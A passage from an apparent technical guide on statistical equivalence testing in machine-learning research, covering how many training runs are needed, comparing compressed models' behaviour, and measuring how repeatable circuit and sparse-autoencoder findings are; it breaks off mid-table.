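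There were two reasons for this. First, a variance estimate is more often too low than too high, because a few large overestimates balance many small underestimates. Second, a few of the 1,000 networks had trained badly, and pilots usually missed them. A pilot of ten runs has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of the worst 5 per cent of seeds.

The remedy is to use an upper confidence bound for the variance in the formula instead of the estimate. With an 80 per cent bound, the success rates rose to 80 and 78 per cent. The average total number of runs, counting both methods and the pilot, rose from 34 to 50 at the wider margin and from 77 to 121 at the narrower one.

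If the researcher treats her three runs per recipe as a pilot, the estimated spread gives the seven runs in the table, but the 80 per cent upper bound on that spread gives 15. She should leave the pilot runs out of the final test. If she kept them, the number of runs would depend on some of the data being tested, and she would have to show separately that the error rate was still 5 per cent.

### Earlier advice concerned detecting differences

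Years ago, researchers in reinforcement learning, where models learn by trial and error, began asking how many runs they needed to detect an improvement, rather than to show equivalence. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared an algorithm with itself, using five runs per side, and found a significant difference (P = 0.031). They too warned that small pilots underestimate the spread, and they advised using at least 20 pilot runs and then more runs in the main experiment than the sample-size calculation gives.

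Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Most published results on the benchmark came from three or five runs, but they found that reliable comparisons of median scores needed 50 to 100, and they recommended reporting interval estimates. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023), in *AdaStop*, found that of 18 papers from a 2022 conference that used a common set of simulated robots, 11 still used three to five runs and only three used more than ten.

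*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference with 80 per cent power. With a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, detecting a gain of five percentage points takes 16 runs per recipe, and detecting a gain of two points takes about 99. By the formula above, showing equivalence at margins of the same sizes takes 18 and 108 runs per recipe if the recipes are truly equal, which is only slightly more. Equivalence claims often need more runs in practice because two recipes are seldom exactly equal, and because the margin should be small enough that a difference inside it wouldn't matter.

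### Claims that every run has the mechanism

All these run counts concern averages. A claim that a recipe *always* produces a circuit concerns a proportion and needs a different calculation. Suppose a share q of a recipe's runs lack the circuit. The chance that n independent runs all have it is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the share that lack it:

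q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Runs, all with the circuit | Share of runs that could still lack it (95% upper bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

For more than about ten runs, the bound is close to 3/n. Even if all three tested runs of both A and B have the circuit, it could still appear in every run of A and in fewer than half the runs of B. A researcher who expects an occasional exception can plan for one, but she then needs 93 runs to keep the bound under 5 per cent. She also has to define in advance what counts as having the circuit, such as a performance loss of at least 0.4 after ablation, or she could adjust the definition until every run qualifies.

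Showing that two recipes produce a circuit *equally often* is even harder. If both do so in 90 per cent of runs, a researcher would need about 155 runs per recipe to show that the two rates are within ten percentage points of each other.

### A rare failure can defeat the test

A test of averages assumes that the runs represent the recipe's whole range, but they can easily miss a rare solution. Suppose recipe E (invented) behaves exactly like recipe A in 85 per cent of runs, with an average share of 0.62 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. The other 15 per cent produce a different solution, in which ablating the circuit removes only 0.02 of performance. E's true average is then 0.53, which is 0.09 below A's and outside the margin of 0.08.

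The formula gave seven runs per recipe. Seven runs of E will all be of the usual kind about 32 per cent of the time, and TOST will then usually show equivalence. Overall, TOST will wrongly show equivalence in about 27 per cent of experiments, rather than the nominal 5 per cent. Reducing the chance of missing the second solution to below 5 per cent takes about 20 runs. A divergent run makes the spread so large that the test will almost certainly fail to show equivalence, so the result depends mostly on whether the experiment happens to include one.

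Knopov and Shvai give the same warning, and divergent runs do occur in language models. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Two of the 50 runs were outliers in accuracy, and only those two had sudden spikes in their training loss. Both were among the ten runs at the largest size. A random sample of three of those ten would miss both outliers about 47 per cent of the time.

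A researcher should therefore report how often divergent solutions occur separately from the average of the other runs.

### Pairs of runs are not independent

Studies of shared features and circuits often compute a similarity score for every pair of runs. Since n runs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, ten runs give 45 scores. These scores are not independent, because each run contributes to nine of them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the score of runs i and j be

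s_ij = m + u_i + u_j + e_ij,

where m is the average, u_i measures how typical run i is, and e_ij is noise specific to the pair. The variance of the average over all pairs is

4σ_u²/n + 2σ_e²/(n(n − 1)).

The first term shrinks only as the number of runs grows. If σ_u and σ_e are both 0.03, the average score over ten runs has a standard error of about 0.019. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give a naive standard error of about 0.008. When differences between runs dominate, the true standard error is larger than the naive one by a factor of about √(n − 1), which is 3 for ten runs. Intervals based on the naive standard error are therefore too narrow and lead to false claims of sameness.

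Brain researchers have the same problem when they show many people a film and correlate brain activity between every pair of viewers. The tutorial *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* warns against ever applying an ordinary t-test to these correlations.

The usual solution is to resample people, or here runs, rather than pairs. The researcher draws ten runs at random from her ten, allowing repeats, averages the scores of all pairs among the runs drawn, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of these averages shows the uncertainty. A run drawn twice forms a pair with itself, with a similarity of 1. She must leave such pairs out, as the brain-imaging study *Individuals who see the good in the bad engage distinctive default network* does, because they make up about one pair in ten and would raise an average similarity of 0.70 to 0.73. For scores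 between recipes A and B, she should resample each recipe's runs separately.

Resampling works poorly with very few runs, but there are alternatives. *Inter-subject synchrony as an index of functional specialization in early childhood* fits a model with a random effect for each member of a pair, much like u_i and u_j above. *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021) computes standard errors for pairs of countries and treats two pairs as independent only if they share no country. The simplest option is to split ten runs into five pairs that share no runs and apply a t-test to the five scores, which is valid but ignores the other 40 pairs.

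### When only one to three runs are affordable

Most of these run counts are impractical for large models. Sellam and colleagues estimated that each of their BERT runs took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's AI chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards. *Pythia* (2023) trained only one copy of each model in a larger family of research models because 25 seeds would have cost about 10 million dollars.

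With three runs per recipe, the researcher would need a margin of about 0.135 to have an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence between truly equal recipes. That margin is too wide for her purpose, because it would include a share of 0.47, well below the 0.52 at which she would stop using her monitoring tool. Although widening the margin is the easiest response, it would be more honest to keep the original one and report the interval, even if it is inconclusive. With one run per recipe, the data contain no information about the spread, so she would have to take it from earlier experiments and assume that these recipes vary just as much.

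She could instead narrow the claim. One run of each recipe and a few thousand items can show that two *checkpoints* are equivalent, but not that the recipes are. Sellam and colleagues describe an intermediate option, comparison with a fixed baseline. If she can train eight runs of recipe A but has only one published model from recipe B, she can test whether A's average is close to that model. This takes about half as many runs of A as a two-recipe comparison would need per recipe, but the conclusion covers only that one model from B.

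Using public collections of runs avoids the cost of training. The collections include the 25 BERT models and the runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied, ten at each of five sizes, with 154 checkpoints saved along each run. Because other people chose the training recipes, a researcher can use these collections to check whether a circuit recurs across seeds, but not what happens when the optimiser changes. Even if all ten runs at a given size show the circuit, the upper bound on exceptions is 26 per cent. A second paper that uses the same ten runs is also not an independent replication.

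A researcher who trains many small models instead of a few large ones can control the training recipe. Van der Wal and colleagues found some evidence that small models can stand in for larger ones, since the information in their models' representations developed similarly at all five sizes. But most of the smaller models lost accuracy late in training while the largest did not, and the two outlier runs occurred only at the largest size. A researcher can therefore use small models to estimate how much ordinary runs vary and still miss a failure that appears only at scale. She needs at least a few large runs to check whether her conclusion extends to larger models.

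A *sequential design* saves runs by testing the data as they arrive. Simply repeating TOST is not valid, because testing at the 5 per cent level halfway through and again at the end raises the risk of a false claim to about 8 per cent. Drug trials compensate for the early look with a stricter threshold. In *10th Anniversary of a Two-Stage Design in Bioequivalence*, for example, the company tests at 2.94 per cent after the first stage. Showing equivalence at that stage with the same power takes about 17 per cent more subjects than an ordinary trial. Where regulators accept such designs, companies may recalculate the size of the second stage from the variability in the first, but must show that the overall risk of a false claim stays within 5 per cent, according to *The bioequivalence study design recommendations for immediate-release solid oral dosage forms*, a review of regulators' rules.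 Koenig, Wolfsegger and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptive two-stage bioequivalence trials with early stopping and sample size re-estimation*, propose combining the P values from the two stages to meet this condition.

Koobs and Koning's method allows a test after every new run. It multiplies a measure of evidence from each step. If the true difference is at least as large as the margin, the product has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, so the researcher can claim equivalence as soon as it does. Multiplying can also combine independent studies, so several groups with three runs each could pool their evidence. The method usually has somewhat less power than a test with the number of runs fixed in advance.

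Not every sequential method can support equivalence. The procedure of Mathieu and colleagues adds runs in batches until it detects a difference or reaches a limit. In one example, two algorithms reached the limit of 30 runs each, and the paper reports that they "perform equally". The test found no significant difference, but it did not bound the size of the true difference. Even a valid sequential test for equivalence will stop early mainly when the first few runs agree closely, which is also when it is most likely to have missed a rare divergent solution. Setting a minimum number of runs from the table of upper bounds limits this risk but saves fewer runs.

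## Tests of whether two models behave the same

Outputs are easier to compare than circuits, so claims about a shared mechanism often begin with evidence of shared behaviour. "The same behaviour" can mean that two models have equal average scores, that they succeed and fail on the same items, or that they give every possible output with the same probability. Models with the same output probabilities have the same expected score, but models with equal average scores can still fail on different items and have different output probabilities.

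### Equal scores, different answers

*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (Patodiya, 2026) compared versions of a family of code-writing models compressed by *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 3-billion-parameter model at about five bits per weight solved 366 of 542 programming tasks, and a 7-billion-parameter model at about three bits solved 363.

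| | 7B model succeeds | 7B model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model succeeds | 318 | 48 | 366 |
| 3B model fails | 45 | 131 | 176 |
| Total | 363 | 179 | 542 |

The totals differ by 3 tasks, but the models disagree on 93, or 17 per cent. If their successes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 239. The lower disagreement is weak evidence of similarity, because some tasks are easy for almost any model and others are hard for all of them.

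Two models can have the same accuracy but differ on individual items, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel in the average. Singh (2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of these they disagreed on some items. In the most extreme case, with 198 items, compression turned 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right.

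Two models can also give different wrong answers to the same item. Singh compressed one model by two methods and found that the two versions' average accuracies on a set of mathematics problems differed by only 0.6 percentage points. However, one version was right and the other wrong on 17.7 per cent of items, and their answers differed on 28.7 per cent.

McNemar's test is the usual one for a table like the one above. Its null hypothesis is that the two accuracies are equal, and it tests whether the counts 48 and 45 differ by more than chance would explain. They do not (P = 0.84), but this is not evidence that the accuracies are equal. The 90 per cent interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 3.5 points, so the models fail an equivalence test at Patodiya's margin of 3 points. The smaller model passes a non-inferiority test, since the interval puts it at most 2.4 points worse. Patodiya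 discloses choosing the margin after seeing the data.

### How much disagreement is noise

The same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran one model twice on about 25,000 items with identical settings, and 1.3 per cent of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model raised this to between 2.4 and 2.8 per cent. The cause is rounding error, which depends on the order in which a computer adds numbers.

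An 8-bit version of the same model gave different results on 8.7 per cent of items, while its accuracy moved by only 0.04 points. Kübler and colleagues argue from such cases that the disagreement rate is a poor sign of whether a model has got worse, and they recommend a one-sided McNemar test instead. That test suits a company checking that its service has not deteriorated. But disagreement well above the rate between reruns of the same model is a difference in behaviour, so it counts against a claim that two models behave the same.

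A researcher can test this with the one-sided method for distances, setting the margin ε somewhat above the rate at which reruns of the same model differ. For Patodiya's two models, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of difference is about 20 per cent, far too high for any strict ε. Noise is unlikely to explain the difference, because each model repeated its own outputs exactly in five reruns on 164 of the tasks.

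### Equivalence tests on compressed models

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a margin in advance. Some recent studies do give one, including *Steering Under Compression* (2026), *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) and *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough* (2026). Perplexity, in the last row of the table, measures how badly a model predicts text.

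| Study | Comparison | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patodiya | About 5 bits per weight against 16, in a 1.5B code model, on 542 tasks | 3 points, chosen afterwards | Equivalent |
| *Steering Under Compression* | Accuracy lost when researchers steer a model by altering its activations, quantised against 16-bit | 3 points, preregistered | Inconclusive for every single model; pooled 8-bit estimate inside the margin |
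| *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* | A fix for numerical-precision errors against no fix, in a 3B model, on 600 mathematics problems | 5 points, non-inferiority | Non-inferior (P = 0.009) |
| *When Local Variance Optimality Is Not Enough* | Two ways of preparing a 1B model for 4-bit storage, nine seeds | 0.05 perplexity | Equivalent (−0.017 to 0.018) |

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* applied the same non-inferiority test to a much weaker model, whose accuracy fell from 2.3 to 2.0 per cent, and obtained P = 0.00004. A model that starts at 2.3 per cent cannot lose 5 points, so the test was almost certain to pass. The paper rightly treats this result only as a consistency check.

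Most comparisons are too small to settle anything. At a margin of 2 points, Singh could show equivalence in 121 of the 1,707 comparisons, and 1,207 showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference. The number of items needed depends on how often the models disagree:

n ≈ d × (1.645 + z)² / δ²,

where d is the disagreement rate. Singh uses z = 0.842, which is right for a single one-sided test. TOST has to pass two, so Singh's item counts give about 60 per cent power instead of the stated 80. Using z = 1.282, as in the earlier formula for runs, raises them by nearly 40 per cent. At the typical disagreement rate of 12 per cent, a margin of 2 points then takes about 2,570 items, not 1,855.

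The number of items a test needs depends much less on the benchmark's difficulty than on how often the two models disagree. The science benchmark GPQA is harder than the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, but compressed models typically disagree with their originals on 5 per cent of GPQA items and 14 per cent of MMLU items. By the corrected formula, GPQA needs about 1,000 items and MMLU about 3,000.

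Adding test items does not reduce the uncertainty from randomness in the compression. Both of Singh's methods tune the compressed weights on a random sample of text, and drawing a different sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight comparisons. An interval computed from items applies to one compressed copy and does not account for variation between copies made by the same method.

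### Items and runs in a study of expert routing

The same distinction matters for interpreting the most direct use of TOST on differently built language models. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many small sub-networks called experts and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained five routing designs with three seeds each. For example, one design uses twelve experts at once, while another uses four in each of three rounds. They compared the designs on language-modelling loss, the logarithm of perplexity. All 10 pairs of designs were equivalent at a margin of 0.03, and 5 of the 10 at 0.02.

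The intervals behind these results come from resampling 50 batches of test text with the trained models held fixed, so they support claims only about those particular checkpoints. By the same method, two seeds of the one-round design differed significantly, with a gap of 0.013 and an interval of 0.005 to 0.021. Five of the ten gaps between different designs were smaller than this gap between seeds.

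Ternovtsii and Bilak also list the perplexity of each of the 15 runs, so a test can use runs as the unit. All ten pairs of designs are still equivalent at a margin of 0.03 under Welch's version of TOST, applied to log perplexity with three runs per design. The interval closest to the margin, for the one-round and three-round designs, runs from 0.0005 to 0.025. At a margin of 0.02, six pairs pass, two of them barely. The main conclusion therefore applies to recipes as well as checkpoints, although three runs per design could easily miss a rare divergent run.

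A standard linear router served as a negative control. Its loss was 0.033 lower than that of the best of the five designs, with an interval of 0.025 to 0.041, so the measurement can detect differences of this size. But the control is a single run, and its router has about five times as many parameters.

The margin is harder to defend, because 0.03 is almost the whole gap to the control. The rule applied earlier to the invented recipe D would set the margin at a quarter of the interval's lower end, or about 0.006, and none of the ten published intervals would fit within that. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) sets a stricter margin relative to the gap. It uses 5 points to compare eight models that it places in one group, when the gap between that group and another is 30 to 48 points.

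Equal loss did not guarantee equal benchmark scores either. On three standard benchmarks, only one of nine comparisons between designs showed equivalence within a 2-point margin, and the design with the lowest loss did worst on two of the benchmarks. This result is weak evidence, because these small models score close to chance on the benchmarks.

### Replacing a human annotator

*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can replace one person in a group that labels data. The null hypothesis is that the replacement changes the group's agreement by more than a margin, so rejecting it supports interchangeability. The study replaced each person in turn with GPT-4o mini and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The margin came from the difference in alpha between two groups of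 people.

For film ratings, alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the test showed equivalence (P = 0.004). For judging whether political statements were true, alpha was 0.098 for people alone and 0.100 with the model, but the test did not show equivalence (P = 0.155).

Neither P value is reliable, because the analysis treats every bootstrap resample as a new observation. Adding resamples can therefore lower P without any new data, and on the film ratings P did tend to fall as their number grew. The political test was also insensitive, because replacing one of 43 people hardly changes alpha. Even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090, well within the margin of 0.034.

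The *alternative annotator test* (2025) leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people at least as well as that person did. A model that agrees *better* than people do will pass, but it should fail the equivalence version in *AltRA-Test* (2026), which needs substantially more items. The original test needs many labels per person. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), 288 people rated only ten pairs each, so the individual tests were too weak to use.

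Interpretability researchers have also begun to use the method. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies it to a language model's descriptions of regions in another model's activations. Three people and the model agreed on all 29 samples, and the paper calls the model statistically indistinguishable from the people. With 29 samples, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 10 per cent.

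### Testing for identical output distributions

Many companies sell access to openly published models, but customers cannot see whether a company has quantised or otherwise altered the weights. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this by testing the null hypothesis that the service and the published weights have identical output distributions. Rejecting the hypothesis shows that the distributions differ, but a non-significant result does not show that they are identical.

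The user sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, and collects about ten completions per prompt from each. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions at which they match. The test statistic, a form of *maximum mean discrepancy*, is

distance = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service) − 2 × (average similarity between them).

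Two identical distributions have a true distance of zero. To get a P value, the user can shuffle the completions between the two sources many times and count how often the distance is at least as large as the one observed.

In simulations, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical signature in the text) with a median power of 77 per cent, but it was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. One company's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding problems and general instructions. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) has since used the test on unofficial resellers of commercial models, and warns that passing does not guarantee faithful service.

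To support a claim of sameness, a user would have to make difference the null hypothesis and test whether the distance is below a chosen margin. Gao and colleagues estimated that one flagged service for Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the published weights, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is a different model. The margin would have to be far smaller than that, and the distance between 16-bit and 32-bit copies of the same model would be a natural choice. Even with such a margin, two different distributions can have a distance of zero, because the measure compares completions one position at a time and can miss differences in how words combine.

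### What equal behaviour implies about mechanism

Two models that compute a behaviour in the same way from input to output will behave the same, so a clear difference in behaviour is evidence against a fully shared mechanism. The models could still share a circuit, because other components also affect the output.

Equivalent behaviour is much weaker evidence for a shared mechanism, since networks can solve the same task with different algorithms. For example, in the routing study's three-round language model design, the first two rounds changed a token's representation in nearly the same direction (a cosine of 0.81, where 1 means identical directions). A variant that routes each round separately made the two changes almost unrelated (a cosine of 0.05), yet the losses of the two designs were equivalent at 0.03.

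How much evidence equal behaviour adds for a shared mechanism depends on the test items. In the invented example, recipe A can look back directly at an earlier sequence, while recipe D has to relay it forward in several steps. Suppose both are 95 per cent accurate on short texts, but on long texts A scores 93 per cent and D scores 40 per cent because it has too few layers to complete the relay. A researcher who tested only short texts would find them equivalent. She should include items on which the rival mechanisms predict different answers, and compare which items each model gets wrong as well as how many.

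Shared errors are more informative than shared successes, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. But shared errors can also have other causes, such as the same mistake in both models' training data. If two models agree on all of 3,000 randomly chosen items, their true disagreement rate on items of that kind is below about 0.1 per cent, but the test puts no limit on the rate for other kinds of items.

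## How repeatable circuit and feature measurements are on one model

Equal behaviour is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, so researchers also compare the models' internals. They estimate each circuit or feature from a sample of items, because they cannot observe it directly, and the estimation method has many adjustable settings. Two estimates from the same model can therefore differ a good deal, and a researcher cannot interpret a difference between two models without knowing how large that variation is.

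### Finding a circuit

Circuit methods treat a model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks (layers that process each position in the text separately). An edge joins two components if the second reads what the first wrote to the residual stream.

The researcher begins by intervening on single edges, using *activation patching*. In the running example, each item is a text in which an earlier sequence starts to repeat. She makes a corrupted copy by replacing the repeated part with random words, so there is no sequence to continue. She runs the model on both versions, then runs the original again with one edge's value replaced by its value from the corrupted run. The drop in the model's score for the right word is that edge's effect on that item.

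She then averages each edge's effect over all the items and selects a subgraph, such as the 100 edges with the largest averages. To check the subgraph, she patches every edge outside it at once and measures how closely the output matches the full model's. This closeness is called the circuit's *faithfulness*.

Patching edges one at a time is slow, so many studies use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, most often with EAP-IG. Another method, ACDC, works through the graph and removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output.

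### Extracting features

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained on another model's activations. Its encoder turns each activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the vector by multiplying each non-zero number by a fixed direction for its position in the list, then adding the results. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few non-zero numbers. Each position in the list, or *latent*, is a candidate feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this training cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

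### Three similarity scores

The *Jaccard index* compares two sets of edges:

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one).

If two circuits of equal size share a fraction s of their edges, their Jaccard index is J = s/(2 − s). An index of 0.56 therefore means that they share about 72 per cent of their edges, and 0.8 means about 89 per cent.

*Best-match cosine similarity* compares two sets of features. The cosine of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. For each feature in one set, the researcher finds the feature in the other set with the highest cosine similarity, then averages these similarities. Several features can have the same best match, so some studies instead pair the features one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest average.

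*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares two whole layers on the same items. If X and Y hold the two layers' activations, with one row per item and each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if one layer's activations are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the other's. Individual features can differ even when CKA is high.

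### Circuits found again from new items

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured how much a circuit changes when the dataset items change, in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). They used three small language models and three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each model and task, they drew 100 resampled datasets and ran EAP-IG separately on each one to find the circuit.

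Méloux and colleagues found an average Jaccard index of 0.56 between circuits from the same model. Across their eight combinations of model and task, the index ranged from 0.33 to 1.00. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one combination reaches it.

This is partly because an edge's effect varies between items. With exact patching, the standard deviation of the effect was often about half its mean, and with the gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over many items reduces this noise, but selection magnifies what remains, because a tiny change in score can move an edge across the cut-off.

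New datasets from the same task generators and paraphrased prompts gave higher overlaps (0.79 and 0.80) than resampled data did. But on one task, the Llama circuits from resampled data gave a different answer from the full model on 66 to 69 per cent of items, compared with 15 to 22 per cent for those from new datasets. Because circuit quality differed so much, the overlaps do not show that circuits are more robust to rewording than to resampling.

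Changing the method had a larger effect. In one Llama model, Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings and compared each resulting circuit with the median circuit, the most typical of the seven. The lowest overlap was 0.086 on one task and 0.071 on another. The circuits had only 3 to 33 edges. The score of 0.071 came from circuits of nine and six edges that shared one edge, and a second shared edge would have doubled it. Both circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of items, and there is little reason to expect two circuits that match the model so poorly to overlap. The score of 0.086 is better evidence of instability, because both circuits matched the model on about 80 per cent of items but shared only three edges.

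Better methods can remove some of the noise. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients and found overlaps at least as high as before. They also found variation that better estimates cannot remove. In GPT-2 small, prompts for the verb task fell into two groups by wording, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. A circuit averaged over both groups is a mixture, so a researcher comparing two models has to use the same mix of wordings for both.

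### One model can have many valid circuits

Even unlimited data might not single out one circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three units, computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each as a sequence of logical operations. No network in the study had exactly one valid circuit with exactly one interpretation.

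These are toy networks, and training them on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations. But *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. For each of several common tasks, it used a search that penalised overlap and found two subgraphs that performed comparably but shared about as many edges as expected by chance. Since two subgraphs from one model can overlap this little, low overlap between subgraphs from different models is not enough to show that the models work differently.

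### Features from different seeds

Sparse autoencoders are trained networks, so their results also depend on the random seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on one layer of a small Pythia model, with different seeds but the same data in the same order. They paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42 per cent were shared. For a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

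When autoencoders were trained with nine different seeds, about 35 per cent of the latents in one still appeared in none of the others. Many of these latents had clear interpretations, so they were not simply failed features. Larger autoencoders shared a smaller proportion of their latents, and longer training increased the proportion. Autoencoders with an older design, which uses the ReLU activation function, were more consistent across seeds, and earlier studies of small ReLU autoencoders had found over 90 per cent of latents shared. If two autoencoders trained on *one* model share 42 per cent of their latents, finding 40 per cent shared between two different models is no evidence that the models differ.

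Sharing a seed can make autoencoders' features match more closely. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think this probably contributed to another team's finding that features matched well between neighbouring layers.

### The floor: how much overlap to expect anyway

Two unrelated circuits will share some edges by chance. If each contains 100 of 1,000 edges, an edge of the first has a one-in-ten chance of being in the second, so they share about 10. The expected Jaccard index is then about

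10 / (100 + 100 − 10) ≈ 0.05.

If two circuits each contain a random fraction p of a model's edges, their expected Jaccard similarity is about p/(2 − p). Two random circuits that each contain half the edges would therefore score about 0.33.

This floor is usually too low, because circuit methods do not pick edges at random. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small under varying settings, and together those circuits used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges. Two random sets of 100 edges would score 0.0015 if drawn from the whole model and 0.12 if drawn from those 464. The 0.12 figure partly reflects the task as well as chance, since some of the 464 edges are there because the task needs them.

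The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks gives a better floor. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models, including addition, logic puzzles and science questions. They scored components instead of edges and kept those that ranked in the top tenth for at least half the items. With EAP-IG, circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. Two random sets, each containing a tenth of the components, would score about 0.05.

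This equals the average that Méloux and colleagues found for repeated searches on the same task. The studies used different models and units, so the figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a score of 0.56 could be near the highest that identical mechanisms would produce, or no higher than unrelated tasks produce.

Li and Subramani also tested whether the circuits were specific to their tasks. Removing a task's own circuit cut accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. In one Llama model, 17 components appeared in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks, which probably do general-purpose work. This result undermines the inference, which researchers have sometimes made, that tasks with shared components use a shared algorithm.

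Circuits of individual neurons, by contrast, were specific to a task but varied between items. Removing a task's own circuit lowered the score by 29 points more than removing another task's circuit, but on average only about 4 per cent of the neurons that mattered for a given item belonged to the task's common circuit. Circuits found by two methods for the same task overlapped by 0.23, less than circuits found by one method for two tasks. A researcher who studies each model with a different method will therefore mostly measure the difference between the methods.

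Best-match scores have their own floor, because the best of many candidates will be fairly similar even by chance. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have an average cosine of zero, but the expected cosine between a random direction and its best match among 32,768 random candidates is 0.15. Real features often cluster in far fewer dimensions, and with 50 dimensions the expected cosine would be about 0.55. One-to-one pairing also selects for high similarity, so it reduces this inflation without removing it. Choosing the matches on one set of items and scoring them on another, as with distances, removes the inflation due to item noise but not the inflation due to having many candidates.

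CKA is inflated when there are few items. Two unrelated layers of random activations with d dimensions and n items score about d/(n + d). For d = 768, the score is about 0.88 with 100 items, 0.5 with 768 and 0.07 with 10,000. Debiased versions of CKA correct most of this inflation.

### The gap between repeats and models

The average overlap of repeated measurements on one model is a *ceiling*, because two models with the same mechanism should score no higher on average. It is natural to divide by the ceiling, and *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) does something similar for performance. It divides a circuit's score on another task by the score of that task's own circuit. Ratios become erratic when the ceiling is low, so a difference is easier to test. A suitable estimand is

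gap = (J_AA + J_BB)/2 − J_AB,

where J_AA and J_BB are the average overlaps between repeated circuits from model A and from model B, and J_AB is the average overlap between a circuit from A and one from B.

Counting shared edges shows why this works. Suppose a search includes edge e with probability p_e in model A and q_e in model B. Two independent searches of A share Σp_e² edges on average, two of B share Σq_e², and one of each share Σp_e·q_e. The gap in shared edges is therefore

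(Σp_e² + Σq_e²)/2 − Σp_e·q_e = ½ Σ(p_e − q_e)².

It is zero only if each edge is as likely to appear in one model's circuit as in the other's, however noisy the searches are. It is half the maximum mean discrepancy used earlier to compare output distributions, applied here to circuits. The expected gap in Jaccard scores also cannot be negative. As with any distance, a single one-sided test against δ is enough.

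In the invented example, suppose the researcher copies a partly trained model and finishes training each copy with a different optimiser. Both copies start with the same heads in the same places, so she can compare edges by name between the two final checkpoints. She finds ten 100-edge circuits in each checkpoint, using new items each time.

| Comparison (invented data) | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
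| Random sets of 100 edges from 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Circuits for this task and an unrelated task, same checkpoint | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint A and checkpoint B, this task | 0.53 |
| Repeated searches of A | 0.60 |
| Repeated searches of B | 0.56 |

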